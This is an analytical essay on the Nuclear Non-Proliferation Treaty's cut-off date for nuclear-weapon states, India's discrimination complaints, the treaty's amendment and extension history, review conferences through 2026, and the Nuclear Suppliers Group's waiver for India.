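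A past date must also stay fixed. If states think the parties will move it to admit a newcomer, the chance in the first row is no longer zero, and the date has the same effect as a future one. Drafters elsewhere have openly accepted that risk, as in a 1982 rule on seabed mining that used a future date.

### Control dates in fisheries

American fishery regulators have faced the same problem. When a fishery has too many boats for its fish, one remedy is to divide the permitted catch into quotas and give each boat a share based on how much it caught in earlier years. Boat owners hear of such a plan long before the rules are ready. Fishing can then increase while the plan is under discussion, because owners have a reason to fish more than they otherwise would, or to enter a fishery that had never interested them, in order to build up a record of catches.

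Fishery regulators handle this problem by setting a control date. A regional fishery council picks a day near the start of its deliberations, and the responsible federal agency, the National Marine Fisheries Service, publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice warns that boats entering the fishery after that day may get no share, and that later catches may not count toward one. This matches the expected treaty in the table, except that the regulators announce the date before they write the rule, so the warning deters a rush for shares during the years of drafting.

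The council for the Pacific coast did this for its groundfish trawlers, which catch species such as whiting and sole, when it set a control date of 6 November 2003. The quota programme did not begin until January 2011, and the service divided the trawlers' shares largely according to catches from 1994 to 2003. Some whiting businesses that had done better after 2003 sued. In December 2011 a federal judge in California found that the service had not properly justified ignoring those later years, and sent the question back. The service reconsidered and kept the original shares, and an appeals court upheld them in 2016.

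The delay made the date vulnerable. After seven years the record it protected was out of date, and the owners of the boats it left out could argue, with some force, that the shares no longer matched the fleet. The NPT, by contrast, opened for signature only eighteen months after its cut-off date, and no new nuclear power appeared in the interval to argue for a later one.

A control date is also easier to enforce than a treaty's cut-off date. The fisheries service can enforce its quotas on every American boat in the fishery, including those whose owners think the date unfair, whereas a state that dislikes its class under a treaty can decline to sign.

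## The charge of discrimination and the replies to it

India declined to sign and defended its refusal by a standard the UN had set before any draft treaty contained a date. On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which laid down five principles for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty should leave no loopholes for nuclear or non-nuclear powers to proliferate. It should contain an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two. It should be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. It should have workable provisions to make it effective, and it should not obstruct regional treaties. According to *NPT@50*, a brief from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, the principles came from a joint memorandum by the eight non-aligned members of the ENDC, including India.

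The Assembly did not define an acceptable balance. India held that a balanced treaty would put the same duties on every state. Mexico would accept different duties if the states giving up nuclear weapons got something of comparable value in return. Much of the later dispute over discrimination goes back to this disagreement.

### India's case in Geneva

V. C. Trivedi, India's representative at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, replied to the identical American and Soviet drafts on 28 September 1967, five weeks after they appeared. The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) gives the speech in full. Trivedi saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". The platitude was the hope for disarmament expressed in the drafts' preamble, and the prohibition was Article II.

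Trivedi noted that British and French delegates had warned years before that more countries would make nuclear weapons unless the existing powers stopped producing them. France itself then became a nuclear power in 1960, and China followed in 1964. Trivedi concluded that new nuclear powers were a consequence of the old ones' arms race, and that a treaty dealing only with the newcomers would fail.

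India therefore wanted Article II rewritten so that every party undertook "henceforth" not to manufacture nuclear weapons. Inspectors would monitor plants that produce weapon-grade material, wherever those plants were. Trivedi suggested that when the missing safeguards article arrived, the committee could fix it by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States". He also noticed that Article I let one nuclear-weapon state help another make weapons, and supposed that this might be a drafting error.

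India proposed a common ceiling on production but not on stockpiles. Trivedi conceded that this would only freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level, so the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept every warhead they had, and India would have had none. India's main objection in 1967 was therefore to a rule that gave a few states what Trivedi called a "tacit licence" to go on enlarging their arsenals, rather than to the arsenals being unequal.

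At an earlier meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Trivedi had denied that India was bargaining at all: "Nobody wants any compensation." Czechoslovakia's delegate offered a reply at another session. He said that mainly non-nuclear states had first pressed for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, without waiting for agreement on disarmament. He was right about the history, since Ireland had taken the idea to the UN in 1959. But India had recorded reservations when the Assembly adopted the Irish resolution in 1961, and asking for a ban does not commit a state to whatever terms the nuclear powers later offer.

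### China's bomb and Indira Gandhi's reasons

India also had a more urgent reason to stay out. It had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. According to IDSA, India's delegation adopted its new position at the ENDC, including the call for the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals, after that test and amid strong demand at home for an Indian bomb.

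American records in the National Security Archive describe a private exchange between Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and the Canadian high commissioner, James George, in December 1967. George warned her that if India refused to sign, Canada's parliament would probably demand a review of economic aid and nuclear cooperation. She answered that Canada and the nuclear powers did not understand her dilemma. With China behind her and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of producing nuclear weapons. The American embassy heard this from Canadian diplomats, so the wording may not be hers. The reported reply does not mention balanced obligations.

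Other Indians seem to have meant the principle more literally. Vikram Sarabhai, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an Indian programme to build nuclear explosives. In April 1968 he nevertheless told an American official that he could support the treaty only if the superpowers froze their nuclear forces, if threatened states got stronger guarantees, and if either all nations or none could make peaceful nuclear explosives.

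India probably would not have joined even a treaty on its own terms, judging by Trivedi's speech, in which he pointed out that China had rejected any treaty of this kind. A production freeze binding only the parties would have stopped India but left China free to build. This is a guess, since nobody offered India such a treaty. India's argument deserves an answer whatever Gandhi's motives were, because a government can make a sound argument for selfish reasons.

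The charge of discrimination is harder to answer because Indian governments tended to make several complaints at once, and a reply that answers one may not answer the others. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, made four in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* published after India's five nuclear tests of May 1998. He objects that the line between the classes is arbitrary, that the duties are unequal, that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and that the arrangement ranks some nations' security above others'.

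### The date

Singh wrote that India could hardly accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". But any date would have excluded someone. A cut-off in 1963 would have shut out China, and one in 1975 would have let in India and shut out Pakistan. Legislators likewise need to set a voting age, though they cannot show that people become wiser on their 18th birthday. Trivedi did not list the date among India's objections in September 1967, although the draft treaty contained it.

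The comparison with a voting age fails in one respect, because a state on the wrong side of the 1967 line can never cross it by waiting. The treaty's original term of 25 years at least offered the prospect of a fresh decision. Singh was especially bitter that the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, which in his view "legitimized in perpetuity" the existing arsenals.

India's second objection to the date is that it favored states that had already done what the treaty was meant to prevent over states that had held back. No reply makes this fair. Defenders can say at most that it happened only once, because the date had already passed and no state could gain the better position by testing later.

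### Unequal duties

Brazil objected most strongly to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives, which the treaty would let only the nuclear-weapon states make. Trivedi spoke of a "super-commercial monopoly". Brazil's ambassador told American officials in May 1968 that the treaty would put his country "under a technological freeze for 25 years", according to the National Security Archive. Brazil and Argentina refused to compromise on this point. The Mexican diplomat García Robles (1968) told his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico* that both had said they could not support the treaty even if the superpowers accepted every change the Latin American states were asking for.

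Mexico accepted the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives but wanted something in return. Its representative in Geneva, Jorge Castañeda, said that such devices were "nothing other than nuclear bombs" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1967), but that states giving them up should have a right to the benefits, at low cost and through an international body. Article V of the treaty grants roughly that. Burr (2018) writes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* that the article has been "virtually a dead letter" because the United States came to treat the devices as weapons with the same risks to health and safety. Brazil therefore lost very little by the ban in the end. India's "peaceful" explosion of 1974 also suggests that the drafters were right to fear a loophole.

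The complaint about inspection is stronger. Trivedi said that if anyone deserved suspicion, it was the states with weapons. Defenders of the treaty can answer that inspectors look for civilian material being secretly diverted to bombs, and a state that makes bombs openly has no need to hide this. But inspection also costs money and exposes industrial secrets, and only the nuclear industries of states without weapons had to bear those burdens. Japan complained of this too. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, which reduced the commercial disadvantage but left the duty to accept inspection just as unequal.

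Supporters of the treaty often reply that states consented to its terms. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Delegates had secured changes to the text the superpowers gave them, and García Robles reckoned that the changes won by Latin American states had brought in at least twenty extra votes. He also warned that many of the 95 votes meant little. Sweden, Libya, Thailand, Pakistan, Indonesia and Chile said that their votes did not commit them to sign.

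Nearly every state eventually joined, which is much better evidence of consent than the vote. Some joined under pressure, though. Soviet ministers warned Japan that a Japanese bomb would be a serious security concern. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, also describes the final text as largely the product of talks between the two superpowers. The argument from consent also fails for India, which never consented to the treaty but is still treated by its parties as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

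A better defence of the unequal duties is that they can serve the states that bear them. Two neighbours without nuclear weapons may each want a bomb if the other gets one, though both would be safer and richer if neither had one. The treaty lets each give up the option in exchange for the other's promise to do the same, verified by inspection. In 1968, American officials saw that some states' decisions were linked in this way. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and the officials expected that if Brazil refused, Argentina and Chile would hold back too.

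This defence works well for Mexico, whose neighbours to the south were all non-nuclear, but it does little for a country whose main rival belongs to the privileged class. Some Japanese thought it imprudent to sign because Japan, like India, lived beside a nuclear China, but Japan had an American security guarantee. India had no such alliance. The non-nuclear states had asked for promises of help against nuclear attack and promises that nuclear powers would not attack them, but the treaty has no article on either, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* points out.

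The United States and the Soviet Union had tried to agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. A Soviet diplomat objected that the American wording would protect West Germany, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff feared a precedent that would restrict their options. So the argument from mutual restraint does little to answer India's complaint, though it answers much of the same complaint from most other states.

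### How the disarmament duty got into the treaty

In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned that non-nuclear states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The joint draft of August did little to calm that fear. On 19 September Castañeda proposed a separate article on the subject, along with articles on peaceful uses, peaceful explosions and regional nuclear-free zones.

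Castañeda said that requiring specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing the treaty altogether. Rodriguez, in *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, notes that Mexico had already rejected proposals to make approval of the treaty depend on such measures. The nuclear powers could promise to negotiate in good faith, though not to reach agreements with one another. Castañeda called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanctions would back it. In October, Canada's delegate asked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament whether a duty to negotiate was really better than a declaration of intent.

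The table follows the proposal through the negotiations that Burr documents.

| Point | Mexican proposal, September 1967 | Joint draft, January 1968 | Final treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party | Each party |
| How soon | "With all speed and perseverance" | Not stated | "At an early date", for ending the arms race |
| Subjects named | A test ban, an end to production, destruction of stockpiles, elimination of weapons and delivery systems | "Effective measures" on the arms race and disarmament | "Effective measures" on the arms race and nuclear disarmament |
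| Treaty on general and complete disarmament | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American delegation disliked "all speed" because other parties might later accuse the nuclear powers of failing to live up to it. Fisher would have preferred a stronger preamble, but Roshchin saw no harm in an article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". In early October the Americans wanted to mention verification and the Soviets did not, so they compromised on "effective measures".

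Myrdal complained in February 1968 that the result was considerably weaker than Mexico's text. She got "nuclear" added before "disarmament", along with the phrase "at an early date". In the final wording that phrase applies to ending the arms race, so the treaty sets no date, even a vague one, for nuclear disarmament. Mexico tried again in May, asking for negotiations to halt the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. State Department officials objected that checking this would mean "standing guard over every weapon", and the final treaty left the words out.

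An Italian idea would have given the promise more force by making the two sides' duties depend on each other. Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani suggested that states should renounce nuclear weapons unless the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protection against nuclear attack. Fisher regarded the idea as a competitor to the treaty and thought the Italian government might be looking for a way to drop the treaty.

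The evidence on whether the nuclear powers kept their promise is mixed. The Soviet Union and the United States together had nearly 38,000 warheads in 1970, over 62,000 in 1985 and about 26,000 in 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The two largest arsenals therefore grew by more than 60 per cent in the treaty's first fifteen years. India's rejected production freeze would have prevented that growth if it had held. The later cuts were very large. But when the parties met in 1995, they made a ban on all nuclear tests their first priority, and Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017) records that the resulting treaty never entered into force, because eight of the states that had to ratify it had not done so. The eight included the United States and China, as well as India.

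The most direct reply is that the treaty requires less than its critics suppose. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007) argues from the treaty's text and negotiating history that Article VI obliges states only to pursue negotiations in good faith. Singh relied on the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 found a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but Ford considers the court's comments legally ill founded. Castañeda's speech supports Ford's reading, since Castañeda proposed the duty to negotiate and said that the nuclear powers could undertake only to try to conclude agreements.

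Article VI imposes a narrow legal duty, but it can still carry a wider political promise. The Assembly's resolution of June 1968 said that effective steps on nuclear disarmament must follow the treaty, according to the United Nations text. Matthew Harries, whom Burr quotes, thinks the article's main political contribution was to make clear that the inequality between the classes "was intended to be temporary". On that view, a state could comply fully with Article VI and still disappoint the governments that had signed the treaty because of it. The complaint that the five broke the law by keeping their weapons is weak, but the complaint about their good faith before 1985 is much stronger, because it is hard to see what that good faith consisted of.

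### Second-class states

Italy's case shows that the complaint about rank was distinct from the complaint about security. Italy had NATO's protection and no nuclear neighbour like India's. Yet American intelligence reported in July 1968 that some influential Italians thought permanently giving up nuclear weapons meant permanent "second class" status for Italy and for Italians. Italy signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975. India's foreign secretary said that India would not give up "an iota" of its hard-won independence by signing. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed".

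Defenders of the treaty answer that it recognises that five states had nuclear weapons without authorising them. They argue that these states had already exploded nuclear devices by 1967, that a treaty ignoring them would have been useless, and that the definition applies only for the treaty's own purposes. Singh came close to accepting this argument when he wrote that India was now a nuclear weapons state and that this was "an objective reality", not a status for others to grant. If so, India was no less a nuclear weapons state because the treaty classed it differently.

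But the treaty also exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from duties and gives each a veto over amendments, so it does more than describe them. Trivedi's phrase "tacit licence" is fair to that extent.

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" overstates the case. South Africa's governments classified people by race and gave them no say in it, whereas the NPT classifies states by something they did, and almost all of them agreed to it. Singh made a better argument when he asked, if nuclear deterrence worked in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

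One reply is that any additional nuclear state adds danger because it can quarrel with all the existing ones. This reply does not depend on thinking India less responsible than Britain or France. Five nuclear states make ten possible pairs, six make fifteen, and nine make thirty-six. The count is crude, since many of these pairs have no quarrel, but a sixth nuclear state adds danger whichever state it is. The danger appeared in May 1998, when Pakistan responded to India's nuclear tests with its own about two weeks later. But if one of the five disarmed, the number of pairs would fall from ten to six, so this argument against India is an equally good argument for British or French disarmament.

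Scholars disagree about how much fairness matters to the treaty's survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that nearly 200 states will keep supporting the rules of the nuclear order only if the few with nuclear weapons respect a general wish for equity and eliminate those weapons. Steven Miller, cited by the National Security Archive, argues more cautiously that the non-nuclear states' belief that the five nuclear-weapon states lack good faith affects their commitment to the treaty, whether or not the belief is correct. The treaty has kept nearly all its members despite half a century of such complaints, which counts against Carnegie's stronger claim.

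Some critics of the ranking did not think that India's tests were an answer to it. Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that the nuclear threat to India had decreased before May 1998, and that making a bomb betrayed India's doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the decision partly to Indian leaders' belief that the country needed nuclear weapons for its security, and partly to a strong public desire for international recognition.

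India's demand changed over time. In 1967 Trivedi asked for one rule on production for every state. Singh later offered the world a choice between "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world", and in practice the second option meant an Indian bomb. Admitting India to the privileged class would have ended its complaint about rank, but Brazil, Italy and Mexico would then have ranked below six states instead of five. India got neither disarmament nor admission, although in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from one of their rules.

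## Why the list of five has not changed, and the exception made for India

Moving the cut-off date forward eight years, to 1 January 1975, would make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The parties could make that change if enough of them agreed. The class has stayed closed mainly because of the amendment procedure in Article VIII, and partly because a 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely removed the one scheduled occasion on which the other parties could have bargained with the five.

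### What it would take to admit India

Under Article VIII, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositaries must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. India is not a party, so a friendly government would have to propose the change for it. The later steps are much harder. The table uses the UN's count of 191 parties.

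| Step | Requirement in Article VIII | What it means with 191 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a conference | A request from one third of the parties | 64 states |
| Approval | A majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party on the IAEA Board | 96 states, with no Board member among the parties missing |
| Entry into force | Ratification by the same combination | 96 ratifications, again with none of those states missing |
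| Effect | Binds only the parties that ratify | Up to 95 states could keep the old definition |

In practice, the five nuclear-weapon states always have seats on the 35-member IAEA Board. India usually has one too, but it cannot vote on the amendment because it is outside the treaty. That leaves up to 34 governments that could each block the amendment alone, either by opposing it or abstaining at the conference, or by failing to ratify it later.

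Article VIII also contains a cut-off date, because an amendment needs the approval of every party that has a seat on the Board on the day the depositaries circulate the proposal. Most seats rotate, so India's supporters could wait for a year when its firmest non-nuclear critics were off the Board, but they would still need China's approval.

The treaty is hard to amend by design. The non-nuclear governments had hoped to use amendments to reduce the discrimination in the treaty, according to Timerbaev, while the American and Soviet co-chairmen thought the treaty's strength depended on a demanding amendment procedure.

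The sponsors would also have to choose a new date. A date in 1975 would admit India but leave out Pakistan, and China, Pakistan's main nuclear supplier, would be unlikely to accept that. India would also gain a veto over later amendments and could use it to keep Pakistan out permanently. A date in 1999 would admit Pakistan too, and one in 2007 would add North Korea. No date would admit Israel, which has no acknowledged test.

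Even a successful amendment might leave India in two classes at once. Under the joint draft of August 1967, an amendment would have bound every party once it took effect. Romania proposed in October that it should bind only those that ratified it, and the co-chairmen accepted the change. Some parties could therefore go on treating India as a non-nuclear-weapon state after the others had agreed that it was not one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that joins an amended treaty is also a party to the old text in its dealings with states that have not accepted the new one, unless it declares otherwise. If Britain had ratified the amendment and Mexico had not, India would owe Mexico, but not Britain, a promise not to make nuclear weapons.

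The parties have never amended the treaty.

### The 25-year term and the bargain of 1995

The first American and Soviet drafts would have made the treaty permanent. Several governments that would have to give up nuclear weapons disliked this, and Timerbaev describes their campaign for a fixed term. In October 1967 Italy proposed that the treaty run for a set number of years and then renew automatically, except for states that had given six months' notice. West Germany, which had no seat at the ENDC but was widely thought to be working through the Italians, suggested five years. A Swiss memorandum argued that nuclear science was changing too quickly for a permanent commitment.

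The co-chairmen offered a compromise in January 1968, and it became the second paragraph of Article X. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The parties could not choose to end the treaty immediately.

The decision on how long to extend the treaty needed only a majority of the parties, and the vetoes in Article VIII did not apply. So the nuclear-weapon states needed the other parties' votes and could not block a result they disliked. A majority could have chosen a short extension and made the next one depend on progress in disarmament.

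On 11 May 1995 the parties to the treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. The Acronym Institute's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998) recounts that 175 of the 178 parties attended the conference, held in New York in April and May. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states, their European allies and many non-aligned states favoured an indefinite extension, and China was willing to accept a long one. Around 25 non-aligned states wanted something shorter or renewable, such as successive terms of 25 years, but they never united behind one option. The conference stated in its decision, reproduced by America's Best History, that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension, so opponents did not have to vote against it.

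In return, the non-nuclear states got a package of political promises:

- a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, and negotiations to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal;
- more preparatory meetings before each review conference, with a mandate to discuss substance as well as procedure;
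- a resolution on the Middle East, which 14 Arab states led by Egypt had demanded because of Israel's nuclear programme.

One of the package's chief supporters called it "permanence with accountability". The treaty became permanent at once, but accountability depended on what the five did later. The test ban has never entered into force, and there is still no ban on producing fissile material. The non-nuclear states had no second extension vote to use in response. Each could still withdraw, but withdrawal is a poor way to punish the five if a state joined because it did not want its neighbours to have nuclear weapons.

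As part of the package, the parties also agreed not to supply nuclear materials and technology to any state whose facilities were not all under IAEA safeguards. This promise, which became important for India, was meant to put pressure on the three states with significant nuclear programmes outside the treaty: India, Israel and Pakistan.

### Review conferences up to 2026

The parties review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The conferences work by consensus, so any party can block an agreed document. They can record what the parties expect of the five nuclear-weapon states, but they cannot change the definition of that class.

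The treaty's parties last agreed on a final document at a review conference in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write that the 2015 conference failed because the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, an unfulfilled part of the 1995 package. They attribute the 2022 failure to Russia's objection to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

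The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, after four weeks in New York. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put his draft forward. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

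The changes to the draft reveal more about the five nuclear-weapon states than the quarrel over Iran, which got most of the attention. An early version said that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this principle among the passages that later versions removed or weakened, along with criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they agreed on little else. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, and China refused talks on its arsenal. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists the five's resistance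 to serious disarmament talks as a reason for the lack of progress.

The draft was never adopted, so the sentence missing from it has no legal effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's obligations remain in force. But the non-nuclear states gave up their vote on the treaty's duration in exchange for a stronger review process, and that process has not produced an agreed final document for sixteen years. The next review conference is due in 2031.

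### The Security Council's answer in 1998

The first direct challenge to the list after 1995 came from two states outside the treaty, India and Pakistan, which declared themselves nuclear powers after their tests of May 1998. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, and urged them to join the NPT without conditions. It also encouraged other states to prevent exports that could help either country's weapons programme.

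The resolution restated an existing rule that neither country could be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. But it also ruled out the idea that a state could gain this status by testing openly and waiting for others to get used to it. The five states that already had this status all voted for the resolution as permanent members of the Council.

The United States was among them. Seven years later, it began removing one of the main disadvantages of India's legal class, without asking anyone to change the class itself.

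### How practice went round the law

India's nuclear trade suffered after its 1974 explosion. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, the liquid that keeps such a reactor running. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The rules are not legally binding, but each member applies them through its own export laws.

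In 1992 the NSG adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to buy a reactor or fuel would have to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. This was stricter than the NPT, which requires safeguards only on what a party supplies. The rule also used the treaty's classes, so India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to open its weapons plants to inspectors before it could buy a civilian reactor.

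Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024) that the George W. Bush administration saw a stronger India as a counterweight to China and included nuclear energy in a wider partnership. The two governments announced their plan in July 2005. American companies could not sell to India under the NSG's rules unless the group made an exception. The United States had pressed for full-scope safeguards in 1992, but it now pressed its partners to exempt India from them, and they agreed in September 2008.

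India's side of the deal appears in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an account of the group's history and rules. India undertook to:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access;
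- support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can produce material for bombs;
- follow the NSG's guidelines and strengthen its own export controls;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.

In exchange, NSG members could sell India nuclear material, equipment and technology for use in its safeguarded civilian facilities. India could then run its civilian reactors on imported fuel and keep more of its own uranium for military use. Under the 2008 arrangement, India did not promise to stop making nuclear weapons or the material for them, although its negotiator had asked in 1967 for a halt to weapons production everywhere.

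The waiver also has no automatic penalty. According to the summary in Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), the group consults if a member thinks circumstances require it. Hibbs notes that revoking the waiver would take consensus, so one supplier friendly to India could block revocation even after an Indian test. Any government could still stop its own sales, because the NSG leaves licensing to its members.

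The waiver for India was compatible with the text of the NPT, since everything sold under it goes to safeguarded plants. It was much harder to reconcile with the 1995 promise to supply only states with full-scope safeguards. That promise was political, so nobody could take the suppliers to court over it. But it was part of the package that led some states to accept the treaty's indefinite extension, and those states had good reason to feel misled.

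India has remained a non-nuclear-weapon state in law. In its 2026 account, the NSG still attributes the 1974 explosion to "a non-nuclear-weapon State", and uses the same label for the two countries that tested in 1998. In trade, however, India is now treated almost like a nuclear-weapon state, with inspectors in its civilian plants but not in its military ones. The suppliers' rules have created the third category that Shaker could not find in the treaty, and India is its only member.

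The commercial results have been modest. India planned twelve power plants with American and French companies, but Hibbs found that none had materialised by late 2024, mainly because India's accident liability rules deterred suppliers. A 2025 Indian law should make the market easier to enter, according to *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* in The EurAsian Times.

### The dispute over membership

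The waiver let India buy from the NSG's members but gave it no part in writing their rules. India applied to join the group in a letter dated 10 May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later, according to The Wire. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) 2001 guidance on new members lists five factors, including whether a state belongs to and complies with the NPT, a regional nuclear-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement. But members "should" consider these factors "among others", so the guidance does not make NPT membership an absolute condition. France took part in the group from 1975, seventeen years before it joined the treaty. At the NSG's meeting in Seoul in June 2016, China's negotiator, Wang Qun, read the guidance more strictly and said he hoped India would sign the NPT, according to Business Standard's *China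 doesn't budge, no NSG for India*. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reported that members made no decision at the meeting but agreed to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty.

India wants the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to judge it on its own record. This amounts to asking for an exception, although India spent decades attacking the NPT for treating states unequally. Pakistan wants a general rule, and its foreign ministry's spokesman called for "non-discriminatory and objective criteria", as quoted in Dawn's *India's bid to join NSG hits dead end*. China supports Pakistan's position, arguing that admitting one state from outside the NPT and not another would be discriminatory.

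Pakistan also has a practical reason to object. The NSG decides by consensus, so whichever of India and Pakistan joins first can keep the other out. Members could ask the first entrant to promise not to block the second, but Hibbs thinks this would compromise the consensus rule. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, tried to draft criteria that would cover every future applicant. One government objected to the procedure, and others suspected that the criteria favoured India.

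The members could accept Pakistan's argument about fairness and agree to general criteria without admitting Pakistan. If the criteria included a record of controlling nuclear exports, Pakistan might fail. In 2004 it confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had shared enrichment technology with Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Accounts differ on whether China alone blocked India's entry to the NSG in 2016. Indian commentary often blames only China for the deadlock, but The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* also names Switzerland and Austria among the states unwilling to give way that year. According to Hibbs, by 2024 a number of significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific, including some that officially supported India in principle, did not yet want to admit India or Pakistan. India had meanwhile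 joined the three main export control groups for other weapons and technologies. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" in them, without giving details.

Ten years after India and Pakistan applied to join the NSG, neither has been admitted. The group still had 48 participating governments in May 2026, by its own account. India was still looking for support in June, when Slovakia, a member, reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to its bid, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. That phrase commits Slovakia to very little. Pakistan was still complaining in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for equitable, non-discriminatory civil nuclear cooperation at UN* (2026).

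### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are in the same class under the NPT, but other governments treat them very differently.

| State | Position under the NPT | Civilian nuclear supply | NSG membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Allowed for safeguarded civilian plants since 2008 | Applied in 2016, no decision |
| Pakistan | Never joined | No waiver, but China supplies reactors | Applied in 2016, no decision |
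| Israel | Never joined | No waiver | Not a member |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, withdrawal disputed | Security Council bans all items on the NSG's lists | Not a member |

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in the same month, long after the cut-off date, so the date cannot explain why only India has a waiver. The Khan affair explains part of the difference. India also offered a much larger market, and the United States wanted it as a partner. Pakistan has relied on China, which keeps selling it nuclear power plants. According to Hibbs, China claims that it agreed to all these sales before the 1992 rule. Many NSG members object, but they have no way to stop the sales.

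Israel has received no waiver, but it has also avoided a resolution like 1172 because it has never openly tested a nuclear weapon. Its silence about its arsenal has contributed to a dispute over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which kept the treaty's parties from agreeing on a final document at their 2015 review conference.

North Korea is the only one of the four that accepted the treaty's duties and then tried to withdraw. Article X requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, and to explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. Those events must relate to the subject of the treaty, but the withdrawing state judges this for itself. Timerbaev traces the wording to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The United States had wanted to list specific grounds for leaving, including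 tests by states outside the treaty, and the Soviet Union had resisted any wording that hinted at China.

In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, and in June it suspended that notice one day before it would have taken effect. Four years later, it asked to attend a preparatory meeting of the parties as an observer. The Acronym Institute reports that the United States and others refused because they still considered North Korea a party, and that North Korea's diplomats then stayed away. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other governments doubted that a state could suspend its notice for almost ten years and then resume it. The parties have never ruled on the question.

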